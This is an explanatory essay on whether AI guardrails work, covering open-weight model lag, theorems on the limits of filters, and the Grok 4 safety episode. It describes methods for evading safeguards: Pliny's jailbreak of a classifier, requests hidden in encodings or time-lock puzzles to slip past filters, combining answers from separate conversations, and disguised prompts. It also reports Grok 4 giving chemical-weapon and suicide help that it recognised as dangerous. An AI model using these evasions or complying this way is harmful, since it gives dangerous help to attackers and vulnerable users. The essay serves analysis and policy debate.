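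Estimates of the lag vary with what people measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gave six to seven months in October 2026, while the AI Security Institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It also found the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Grok 3 came out the next month, so people who said then that the technology would spread regardless had unusually good grounds.

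In biology, open-weight models nearly matched closed ones at one point. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Troubleshooting is the kind of help that the tutor argument treats as dangerous, although answering test questions isn't the same as making a weapon.

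The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly answers this argument. It notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers. On that view, a guardrail on a popular chatbot still stops people who would only type a question into it.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because other people can do the technical work. Venice.ai, a commercial chatbot service, runs open models for its customers through an ordinary website. Its founder, Erik Voorhees, said in an interview with Chris (2025), *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*, that the company usually offers leading models within hours or days of their release and tests them for censorship first. Customers of such a service don't need to know how to remove a model's safeguards. According to the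 safety report, attackers can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Because open models lag behind hosted ones, a guardrail on a new hosted model can keep its newest abilities from most people for a few months, and the next model then brings newer ones. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but argue that if a few months is all anyone can gain, the priority should be to prepare for when the capabilities are widely available. If so, the value of guardrails on hosted models depends largely on how defenders use those months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

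### Honest users and free speech

Pliny's example of the burden was a chemistry professor who runs a nonprofit developing AI tools for research. By Pliny's account, a classifier on Claude kept blocking the professor's harmless requests until Pliny jailbroke the model to get the information. The story illustrates over-refusal well, but it also counts against the claim that guardrails don't slow anyone down, because the professor needed help from one of the world's most practised jailbreakers to get past the classifier.

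Pliny also opposes guardrails on principle. Pliny told the podcast that "information wants to be free", with perhaps "a few exceptions", and that companies that decide what is acceptable for everyone are on a slippery slope. For Stephen Downes (2025), in *elder-plinius*, the interview raised the question of whether guardrails censor an AI's users as well as the AI.

Voorhees allows fewer exceptions. He rejects the premise that a central authority can find the right balance between free speech and ethical use, and holds that an exchange between a person and a machine cannot be unethical, because it has no victim. A bad actor may later use the text to do harm, but he thinks this no more justifies limiting speech with a machine than limiting speech with a pencil. The pencil is a poor comparison for the disputed cases, because it records what the writer already knows, whereas people ask a chatbot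 for things they don't know.

Nous Research, which develops open-weight models, took a similar line in 2025, presenting its Hermes 4 models as "unencumbered by censorship". In VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*, a commentator named Shaughnessy praised the models for lacking disclaimers and excessive caution, which Shaughnessy called "annoying as hell" and bad for innovation. The company built a test of 166 prompts in 32 categories that frontier models typically refuse, in which models score higher for refusing less. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 51.3 for Grok 4 and 11.34 for GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 5.6, so an open-weight model can be very restrictive until someone alters it.

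However, Nous scored refusals as correct in three of the 32 categories: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. Nous, which sells freedom from censorship, had therefore accepted that models should refuse some requests, and it disagrees with OpenAI about which ones.

Established free-speech organisations make even narrower arguments. John Coleman of the American group FIRE (2026) called AI "an expressive tool" whose users keep their First Amendment rights, but said that lawmakers must address genuine harms. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, asked for "clearer, rights-based guardrails" after a 2025 study of how chatbots handle lawful but controversial topics. Neither statement defends answering requests for weapons instructions. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, the think tank's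 executive director reported that people around the world support strict guardrails on what AI can create. That support makes it harder to present guardrails as something companies impose on unwilling users, though it does not make a restriction right.

### Prevention in the physical world

Pliny expects the measures that prevent harm to come in "meatspace", the physical world. Pliny said a government that wants to stop people from making methamphetamine should restrict purchases of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make it, as some already do. The show notes to another interview, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, describe guardrails as "security theater" that does nothing for real safety.

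Kapoor and Narayanan give a more developed version of this argument. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information, and each requirement gives defenders a chance to intervene. They recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, tracking of access to dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI so that others can find the gaps. These measures work whether the attacker used a jailbreak, an open-weight model or a textbook. The blog Educated Guesswork reaches a similar conclusion, although it calls guardrails "modestly effective" for hosted models.

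This is good advice, but it is not a reason to drop guardrails. Physical controls are incomplete too. People still make methamphetamine despite restrictions on pseudoephedrine, so anyone who dismisses guardrails because they can be broken would have to dismiss those restrictions as well. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have done little of what they recommend, partly because it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. A company, by contrast, can change a classifier in an afternoon. Until the screening exists, comparing it with guardrails means comparing a planned defence with one that already works, though imperfectly.

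Some harms also leave little to intercept. Pliny's example of an attacker switching to an open model was someone writing malware, which needs no controlled materials. The downstream defence against malware is to repair vulnerable software before anyone attacks it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. This strengthens the case for faster updates, but it also shows that AI can strain downstream defences at the same time as guardrails.

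### What evidence would decide each premise

If one frontier model withstood a long, open and well-funded attack, that would refute the premise that people can jailbreak every model. That is unlikely to happen soon, and it would be more useful to measure how success depends on skill and time. The hours Davies gives are for a specialist team. A test that gave ordinary users a week, the published jailbreaks and an account monitored by the company would better show whom guardrails stop.

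To find out whether public information makes guardrails redundant, researchers would have to give two similar groups the same task, let both use a search engine but only one use the chatbot, and have experts check the results. Listing the facts available online would not be enough.

The argument from open-weight models needs evidence of how far they lag behind frontier models on dangerous tasks and whether people who are refused switch models. Testers can measure the lag after removing the open models' safeguards. Switching is much harder to measure, because a company can't see what users do after they leave. Police and court records could show which tools offenders tried first and what they did after a refusal.

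A company could follow up on a sample of honest users' wrongly blocked requests to find out whether each person rephrased the question, lost a day's work or gave up. The results wouldn't persuade Voorhees, because his objection doesn't depend on how many people a restriction inconveniences.

Physical controls are the easiest to test, because investigators can place suspicious orders and see how many suppliers fill them. A chatbot guardrail would add little protection against that kind of weapon if suppliers caught nearly all of the orders, but the case for relying on physical controls alone would be weak if many went through.

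## 2023 to 2025: Proofs that no filter can catch everything

Between 2023 and 2025, theorists published several proofs that no filter can catch everything harmful while still letting ordinary requests through. The proofs need that second condition because a filter that blocked every message would catch everything. This impossibility claim is the strongest form of the argument against guardrails, because Pliny's series of jailbreaks shows only that guardrails have failed so far. The proofs define chatbots and filters differently and make different assumptions about the attacker.

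### Bad behaviour that training leaves in place

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a chatbot with no separate filter, whose only guardrails are its training and its standing instructions. They score each sentence for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of two text generators:

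P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. The number α is the weight of the bad generator before the user has typed anything, and refusal training makes it smaller. The theorem has three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The bad generator's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two generators stay distinguishable, differing by at least β per sentence on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

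Then for every ε > 0 there exists a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof resembles updating a belief on evidence. A model tends to continue a text in the manner of whatever probably produced it, so each sentence in the prompt that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β. After enough such sentences, the weight on P₋ is no longer small, even if it started at a tiny α.

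For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If the values are 20 and 10, α is about two in a billion, and the bound for ε = 0.1 is 2.4 sentences. Training that made the bad generator a million times rarer would raise the bound by only about 1.4 sentences.

This is less damaging to refusal training than it sounds, because a short prompt can be hard to find. The proof uses the bad generator itself, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used an approximation, which made Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model, misbehave within a few sentences. They tested agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, and a model can behave badly on either without knowing any chemistry. A useless recipe for a nerve agent could score −1 for harmfulness, the same as a working one.

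The theorem also implies that guardrails help somewhat. A fixed instruction at the start of the conversation lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length, and the model's earlier refusals make later attempts harder. The theorem does not apply if α is zero, meaning the model cannot produce the behaviour at all.

### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines a filter as a function that passes permitted texts and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. Some filters check only wording, for example against a list of banned terms. The paper's theorems concern filters that judge what a text means or what a program would do.

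One result comes from Rice's theorem of 1953. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way. Such an algorithm could also be used to work out whether any given program will ever stop running, which is known to be impossible. No filter can therefore sort all possible programs into malware and harmless code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to chatbots, which produce limited text. The theorem also covers only programs, so it does not apply to a chemical recipe.

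Their other theorem does cover texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user specifies, and that the filter cannot determine which codes the user can reverse. It also assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit either every text or none. For any permitted text, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into it. The user may be able to reverse that code, so the filter would have to forbid the permitted text as well.

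This rule forbids any text that may encode dangerous content, which includes even a shopping list, because under some conceivable code the list stands for a weapon recipe. A working filter can instead estimate how likely that is, and it can check the user's instructions as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover a filter that checks both together.

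Glukhov and colleagues also describe attackers who collect permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. They call defending against this "in most cases futile", but add that the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together. Novices, who would gain most from a chatbot acting as a tutor, are the least likely to know this.

Glukhov and colleagues propose treating chatbot filtering as a computer security problem. Security engineers are used to problems without complete solutions, and they manage them by controlling who can access what and by monitoring users. Glukhov and colleagues still expect better detectors to make attacks harder.

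### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) contains the proof that has had the most attention. The proof concerns a powerful, untrusted model with one filter on its prompts and another on its answers. The prompt filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. That is realistic, since companies want filters to be cheap and quick.

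Their main theorem says that for every model M, and every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts G, there exist an altered model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts G′ with these properties:

- M′ answers innocent prompts almost always exactly as M would.
- Prompts from G′ get harmful answers out of M′.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can reliably tell the prompts of G′ from those of G.

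The filter must therefore let the harmful prompts through or block innocent ones too.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make, but opening one takes a set amount of computation that extra computers working in parallel cannot speed up. In the proof, an innocent-looking prompt contains a harmful request locked in such a puzzle, which the model has time to open but the filter does not.

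Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that such puzzles exist, but no proof. Even the security of public-key encryption is unproven, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI could end encryption as we know it* points out. If the assumption turned out to be false, the theorem would lose its basis, but real filters would not work any better.

Ball and colleagues separately prove a limit on filters that read a model's answers, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. For every model, there is an altered version and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the altered version's harmful answers from the original's harmless ones. The harm may appear only after someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise in the text. Their example of a hard case is a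 business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain customers. Plain instructions for making a nerve agent are much closer to the easy case.

The theorems prove that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. Ball and colleagues admit that M′ is contrived, since it is built to look for hidden puzzles and obey the instructions inside them. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when a thief took more than $60 million from the Ethereum network through a flaw once considered theoretical. They also argue that an outside filter should work whatever model it is attached to. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on one filter for every company's secret model, but it has less force against a company filtering a model that it trained and can inspect.

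Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a practical attack, inspired by the theorem, that exploited the gap between filter and model in deployed chatbots, including Grok. It needed no real cryptography. Ball and colleagues' revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), tests two small, publicly available filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard missed 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. Those prompts contained no puzzles, so the misses reflect ordinary inaccuracy, which better training could reduce. When the experimenters disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra work, Llama Guard missed between 66% and 88%. This test is closer to what the theorem describes, though a larger filter might have caught them.

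### Judgement inside the model

Ball and colleagues' main proof assumes that the filter is weaker than the model and has no access to its internals, so they do not conclude that safety is hopeless. A system that can decode a hidden request can, in principle, also judge it, which is what they mean by saying that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. In the revised version, they conclude that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing power comparable to the model's own, and they want government auditors to have that access too. Some companies already do part of this. OpenAI, for example, has a classifier that reads GPT-6 Astra's activations, which gives it information about the model's internal work that the filter in the proof lacks.

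The proof shows that weak external filters are not enough in the worst case, but it does not show that strong internal ones would be. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would align a filter as powerful as the model, and their result on filtering answers holds even against more powerful filters. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also suggests that relying on trained-in judgement is risky, because a prompt may undo training that only makes bad behaviour rare.

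Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested training and filtering together by putting filters with limited computing budgets around models that already had safety training. More filtering reduced the rate of harmful answers, but for every model the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, however, so some of the remaining answers may have been harmless text with alarming words in it.

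### Replies and later theorems

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object to Ball and colleagues' result on filtering answers. The proof lets an adversary design both the model and the measure of harm, which then communicate through a hidden message the filter cannot read. Villa and colleagues argue that such a system would already fail the more basic requirement of behaving acceptably when nobody is attacking it.

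They also prove a more hopeful result, that if a model securely meets one goal, such as being helpful, and a filter securely checks another, such as being harmless, the combination securely meets both. They suspect the filter has to be about as complex as the model, which agrees with Ball and colleagues. The theorem assumes a secure model and a secure filter, and building those is most of the difficulty.

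*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the argument from Rice's theorem to whole AI systems, concluding that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary system is aligned. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives the clearest account of the limits of such results. For a model that can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

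Infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million but only one in a million is. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, and write that "None of this shows that guardrails are ineffective." But a low average gives limited protection against an attacker who searches for the exceptions, so Amer and colleagues want rules for guardrails to state both a tolerated error rate and the kind of adversary assumed.

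If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a filter could in principle look each one up in a complete list. The list would be impractically long, so the obstacle becomes the computing resources a filter needs, which Ball and colleagues' theorems address.

Some rules are easy to enforce exactly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each answer for a short list of secret values. The filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. No such list exists for dangerous chemistry. Even with a list, a filter that matches exact text could miss a secret that the model had encoded, so it can enforce its rule perfectly and still let the secret out.

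### Accounts and bans

These theorems are about texts, and none includes a company that can close an account. The risk of a ban limits how often an attacker can try again. As an invented example, suppose that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and each failure carries a 5% chance of a ban. An attacker with one account then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, while someone who can open ten accounts, one after another, has about an 84% chance. The difficulty of opening a new account can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the filter.

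## July to November 2025: Grok 4 answers without being tricked

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 as its most advanced model. Over the next two days, an anonymous tester asked it for dangerous help in plain words, and it complied. Because the requests were not disguised, no theorem about hidden codes is needed to explain the result. The tester described the results on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write.

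The requests covered chemical weapons, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda, nuclear weapons, a biological agent and suicide. The tester did not use role-play, invented scenarios or gradual escalation, and at most gave a flimsy excuse for asking. Grok 4 complied in every category. The tester concluded that the model had "no meaningful safety guardrails", a phrase Al-Sibai quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.

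Grok 4 reasons before it answers and shows the user a summary of that reasoning. In several of these conversations, the summary described the request as dangerous or illegal, and the model then answered it anyway. The tester inferred that Grok 4 could recognise harmful requests but had no tendency to refuse them. That is plausible, though a summary is an unreliable guide to what a model computes. In the biological case, the summary described a search for xAI's own announcements, which had nothing to do with the request. If the inference is right, the problem should have been easy to fix, since xAI only had to get the model to refuse requests it already recognised as harmful.

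By 15 July xAI had added what the tester called rudimentary keyword filters, apparently for chemical, biological and self-harm queries. The filters blocked some questions but none of the approaches in the post. The next day the tester spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and saw no further changes. The tester thought that xAI had never meant Grok 4 to answer such requests, and that the company had classifiers for them that worked badly.

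The informal test had no fixed set of prompts, and the tester did not report repeating each one, so the results can't show how often Grok 4 would have refused. No chemist or biologist checked the answers, which looked detailed but may have been wrong. The tester also did not put the same requests to other companies' models. But a single transcript is enough to show that Grok 4 answered a plain request for a chemical weapon, which a working guardrail should always prevent.

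LessWrong screens first posts from new accounts by sending them to language models. OpenAI's software mistakenly rejected this one, a warning about missing safeguards, as a possible violation of its usage policy.

### The missing safety report

xAI had published no model card for Grok 4, so outsiders had nothing to compare with the tester's account. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that several of its rivals had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for their most powerful models. xAI had not joined that promise. But at Seoul in 2024 it had undertaken to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed.

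Researchers at two competitors publicly criticised xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called its conduct "completely irresponsible". He wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He added that even DeepSeek's R1 "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless". He conceded that OpenAI and Google had problems with their own safety reports, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented their findings.

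Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. His complaint and Marks's were still easy to check, because anyone could see that xAI had published no report. It was harder to check whether the company had tested the model. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no tests of dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

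Hendrycks's reply is compatible with everything the anonymous tester found. A dangerous-capability test measures what a model knows or can do, and developers usually run it with the safeguards off. It doesn't measure whether the product refuses dangerous requests. A company could therefore test a model thoroughly, learn that it is very good at virology, and still release it without safeguards that make it refuse.

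xAI published Grok 4's model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, xAI reported that the model scored 60% through its developer interface and 71% in its consumer version, compared with 22.1% for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored 47% and 44% respectively, compared with 38.4% for human experts. xAI later cautioned that such human baselines probably underestimate experts working on their own specialism. It did not date the tests, so they may not be the ones Hendrycks meant. If they were, xAI knew in July that it had a strong reason to put guardrails around biology. According to Nolan, Marks had wondered whether the company's tests "would seem to necessitate additional safeguards".

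### Brand safety or negligence

In comments on the LessWrong post, people who all took AI risk seriously disagreed about whether the results mattered. One commenter asked readers not to confuse the causes of existential risk with "brand safety", the effort to keep a product from embarrassing its maker. This commenter argued that the danger of human extinction depends on how capable AI systems become. In the commenter's view, any language model will produce hideous text until its developer trains it not to, and that training does nothing to stop a far more capable successor from disempowering people.

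The commenter even suspected that training models to refuse might do slight harm. Some safety researchers hope to use AI systems to supervise other ones, and a supervisor that never refuses an instruction could be easier to work with. The commenter admitted that refusal training might help instead, and that the effect was probably small.

Another participant, known in the thread only as Igor, agreed that capability matters more than refusals. But he argued that xAI was negligent compared with other companies because Grok 4 would help with a nerve agent. The first commenter replied that it isn't negligent for a company to skip useless "safety theater".

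The August model card changed this argument, because in it xAI acknowledged that Grok 4 had strong biological and chemical abilities and said it relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. A later commenter in the thread concluded that Igor had been right, and that if those safeguards did not work, xAI had failed at a basic precaution it had chosen and either didn't know or wasn't telling the truth. The commenter added that openly admitting the misuse safeguards were theatre would have been a better sign about xAI's future conduct.

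Igor has the stronger case on the narrow question of what the episode shows about xAI. A company that can't check whether its chatbot answers a plain question about nerve agents is unlikely to do well at harder checks. His argument doesn't establish that refusals reduce the risk of extinction, and he didn't claim that it did. The brand-safety argument leaves out every harm smaller than extinction, including poisonings and suicides, which aren't brand problems.

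The tester mostly accepted the point about extinction and worried more about people in crisis. The first commenter saw an example of Grok answering a question about self-harm and was glad that it had answered directly instead of imposing its own sense of propriety. The commenter did not believe that those particular instructions would seriously hurt anyone. The tester replied that other wordings led to similar answers, especially late in a conversation, but had not tried a realistic exchange with a user in distress.

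Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, later came closer to doing that. For *Grok and @grok on X*, its staff used accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17 and were still testing in January 2026. They found that Grok responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. When staff presented thoughts of self-harm as a joke, Grok accepted the joke and did not try to assess the danger. Because staff were posing as teenagers, the results don't show how many real users were harmed, but they support the tester's main concern.

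xAI's written refusal policy also gave this risk less attention, since it dealt with harm to others. *AI #132 Part 2*, an edition of Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces the list of forbidden subjects from the system prompt. The list covers violent crime, weapons, hard drugs, hacking and the sexual exploitation of children, but has no entry for suicide or self-harm. xAI assigned those requests to a separate input filter instead.

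Other commenters saw Grok 4 as an accidental experiment. One was interested to see whether releasing such a model to the public would cause real problems. Another feared that sceptics would cite the absence of a disaster as proof that safety testing is unnecessary. The release is weak evidence on either question, because nobody outside xAI could see what most users asked or did afterwards.

### What outside testers found in July

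The LessWrong tester had recorded no meaningful refusals, but Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports more mixed results. The firm sent Grok 4 three sets of 100 prompts through xAI's developer interface, and people scored every reply. Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 11% of straightforward harmful requests, 15% of overtly malicious ones and 90% of jailbreaks.

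Grok 4 refused most of the harmful requests that Holistic AI made directly. The two findings can both be right, because Holistic AI's direct requests included misinformation, hate speech and fraud, while the LessWrong tester asked about weapons, drugs and suicide. A model may well have learned to refuse a request for a racist slur but not one for a nerve agent. But Holistic AI's results do contradict the broadest version of the tester's claim, that Grok 4 had no guardrails to bypass.

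SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025), based on an interview with the firm's researchers, puts the test at 100 prompts across all three categories. The firm's own figure is more believable, since an even split of 100 would leave 33 or 34 prompts per category, and no whole number of unsafe answers out of either rounds to 11%. With 100 jailbreaks, the 95% confidence interval around the 90% failure rate is about 82% to 95%, if we generously assume the prompts were a random sample. As with its audit of Grok 3, Holistic AI was advertising a service.

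That month, the OECD's incident monitor also recorded, in *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025), that researchers had jailbroken the model within two days by combining known attacks. The rest of the evidence suggests that they didn't need to combine them.

A test by SplxAI, which sells AI security testing, helps explain why the results differ so much. In *Grok 4 Without Guardrails* (2025), the company ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 under three conditions. With no system prompt, Grok 4 scored 0.42% for safety, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 18.04%. With a short system prompt like one an ordinary software company might write for a finance chatbot, Grok 4 scored 98.81%. With a version of the prompt that SplxAI's own tool had strengthened, it scored 100%.

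SplxAI sells that tool, but its own test showed that the basic prompt had already produced nearly all the improvement. Dorian Granoša, who led the research, concluded that a few dozen lines of carefully tested instructions could be enough to bring the model under control, according to CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake*. That fits the LessWrong tester's suspicion that the model could recognise danger but had never learned to act on it.

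SplxAI's comparison also makes the July release harder to excuse, because a guardrail of a few dozen lines of text stopped most crude attempts. The comparison is useful for the futility debate because it holds the model and the attacks constant and changes only the guardrail. People who say that guardrails do not slow anyone down would have to explain the difference between 0.42% and 98.81%. They could fairly reply that SplxAI ran a prepared set of attacks and did not hire a skilled person to keep trying.

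### xAI's August figures

xAI adopted much the same remedy. For its August card it measured the answer rate, the share of requests that Grok 4 answered when it should have refused. xAI wrote a large set of queries showing clear intent to commit various crimes and had another AI model judge whether each reply was a proper refusal. It then repeated the queries with jailbreaks added. With the refusal policy in the system prompt, the answer rate was 0.00 for plain requests and no higher than 0.01 for jailbreaks.

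These figures describe the product in August, so some of the contrast with Holistic AI's 90% may reflect a real improvement, but not all of it can. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, tested Grok 4 for *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. About a week after xAI published the card, the model still answered a direct request for instructions on a chemical weapon. A week later it no longer did. Some words now triggered a filter, and the model itself sometimes refused.

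Stein-Perlman was puzzled that xAI's figures could be consistent with what he had seen, and guessed that its test contained only queries in which the user openly stated a wish to do harm. xAI's own description supports this guess. A request for instructions that gives no motive does not demonstrate clear intent, so Grok 4 could answer it and still score 0.00. But people who want to make a weapon have no reason to say so. The test measured how well Grok 4 followed xAI's refusal policy, which was narrower than most readers of "answer rate" would assume.

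A rate that rounds to 0.00 may be almost half a percent, or nearly 20 answers in a set of 4,000 queries. xAI did not break the rate down by subject, so readers can't tell whether any such answers were scattered harmlessly or all concerned one kind of weapon. For tasks in which the model acts through software tools, such as carrying out a fraud, xAI reported that Grok 4 complied with 14% of malicious requests even without a jailbreak.

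Stein-Perlman mainly complained that xAI relied on its safeguards but had not reported any red-teaming of them. He also noticed that the company had quietly edited the card. The first version named the UK's AI Security Institute as having tested Grok 4's hacking ability. A day or two later, xAI had removed the name but kept the claim that third-party testing had found the model weaker than a human professional.

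Wyatt Walls, an experienced tester quoted in *AI #132 Part 2*, examined the new instructions in the system prompt. He expected them to make jailbreaking materially harder and perhaps deter many people, but wrote that they "won't stop good jailbreakers".

### Grok 4.1 and the limits of one-message tests

xAI published the card for Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. It had now trained the model on examples of good refusals and built a stronger input filter. It also disclosed a mistake. The test set contained prompts in six languages, but xAI had scored only the English ones for its earlier cards. With all six included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it replied directly.

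| Test | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbroken requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI, Grok 4, July | 11% and 15% | 90% |
| xAI, Grok 4, August (English only) | 0% | 0–1% |
| xAI, Grok 4.1, November | 5–7% | 0–2% |

The November figures show how much a test can miss when it leaves out most of the languages people use. If English made up a sixth of the set and Grok 4.1 answered 1% of the English prompts, it would have answered an average of about 8% in the other five languages. The figures don't show that Grok 4.1 was worse than Grok 4, because xAI never published the corrected rate for the older model.

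xAI reported that Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests without a jailbreak and 2% with one. Jailbreaks are unlikely to have made the model safer, so xAI probably counted only the jailbreaks that unlocked requests the model had previously refused. In that case, the 2% comes on top of the 7%.

xAI tested the new input filter separately. It missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biology and almost none for restricted chemistry. When testers added text designed to mislead the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. A request that slips past the filter still has to get past the model's own training. If the two failed independently, at rates of 20% and 2%, only 0.4% of disguised biology requests would succeed. But a disguise that fools one may also fool the other, and then the figure could be as high as 2%.

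Even a 2% attack success rate isn't reassuring, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. If a company tests 50 jailbreaks and one always works while the other 49 never do, it will report a rate of 2%, but anyone who copies the working one from a website will succeed every time. This is why Stein-Perlman objected to measuring robustness on a fixed set of prompts. He wanted people to attack the product freely and the company to watch for new jailbreaks and respond quickly.

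xAI's tests also ended after a single message. A real user can rephrase a refused question, ask for a missing step or return to the subject after an hour of harmless talk. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companion character for teenagers kept within its limits at first but drifted into sexual content in long conversations. That is a different hazard from weapons instructions, and the companion is a different product from the chatbot xAI tested. Still, a test that stops after one reply could not have detected the same drift in either.

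## 2025: Finding the holes in public and patching them afterwards

xAI did not rely only on its own tests. Grok also answers questions on the social network X, where anyone can read its replies. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which came out on the same day as the Grok 4 model card, the company describes this public scrutiny as an "accelerant" for finding and reducing risks. It says that it watches the exchanges on X and responds rapidly when a risk appears. xAI repeated the claim in its framework of 30 December, where it also listed public comments on X among the ways it may learn of a critical incident.

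On this view, the method worked during the Grok 3 weekend, because users found dangerous answers, complained loudly and got a partial patch. The reasoning is respectable, since millions of users will try things that no test team would think of, in languages and for purposes that prepared prompts reproduce poorly. xAI also hosts Grok, so it can act on a complaint the same day.

The best evidence for xAI's claim is the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump, which users found within days and xAI then removed. Weapons requests are harder for the public to catch. In the August framework, xAI concedes that people mostly use AI in private, which makes user reports less useful than they are on a social network. If someone asks the Grok app about a nerve agent, X users can't see the exchange. xAI's examples of what it can spot on X are untruthfulness and sycophancy, which appear in public replies.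 The company gives no figures for how many problems the public found or how long it took to fix them.

Stein-Perlman objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seemed to have no plan for noticing and responding to new attacks. He also pointed out that xAI did not specify whether jailbreaks counted in its limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted queries. The December version of the framework left that unclear, but it lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in line with a new Californian law.

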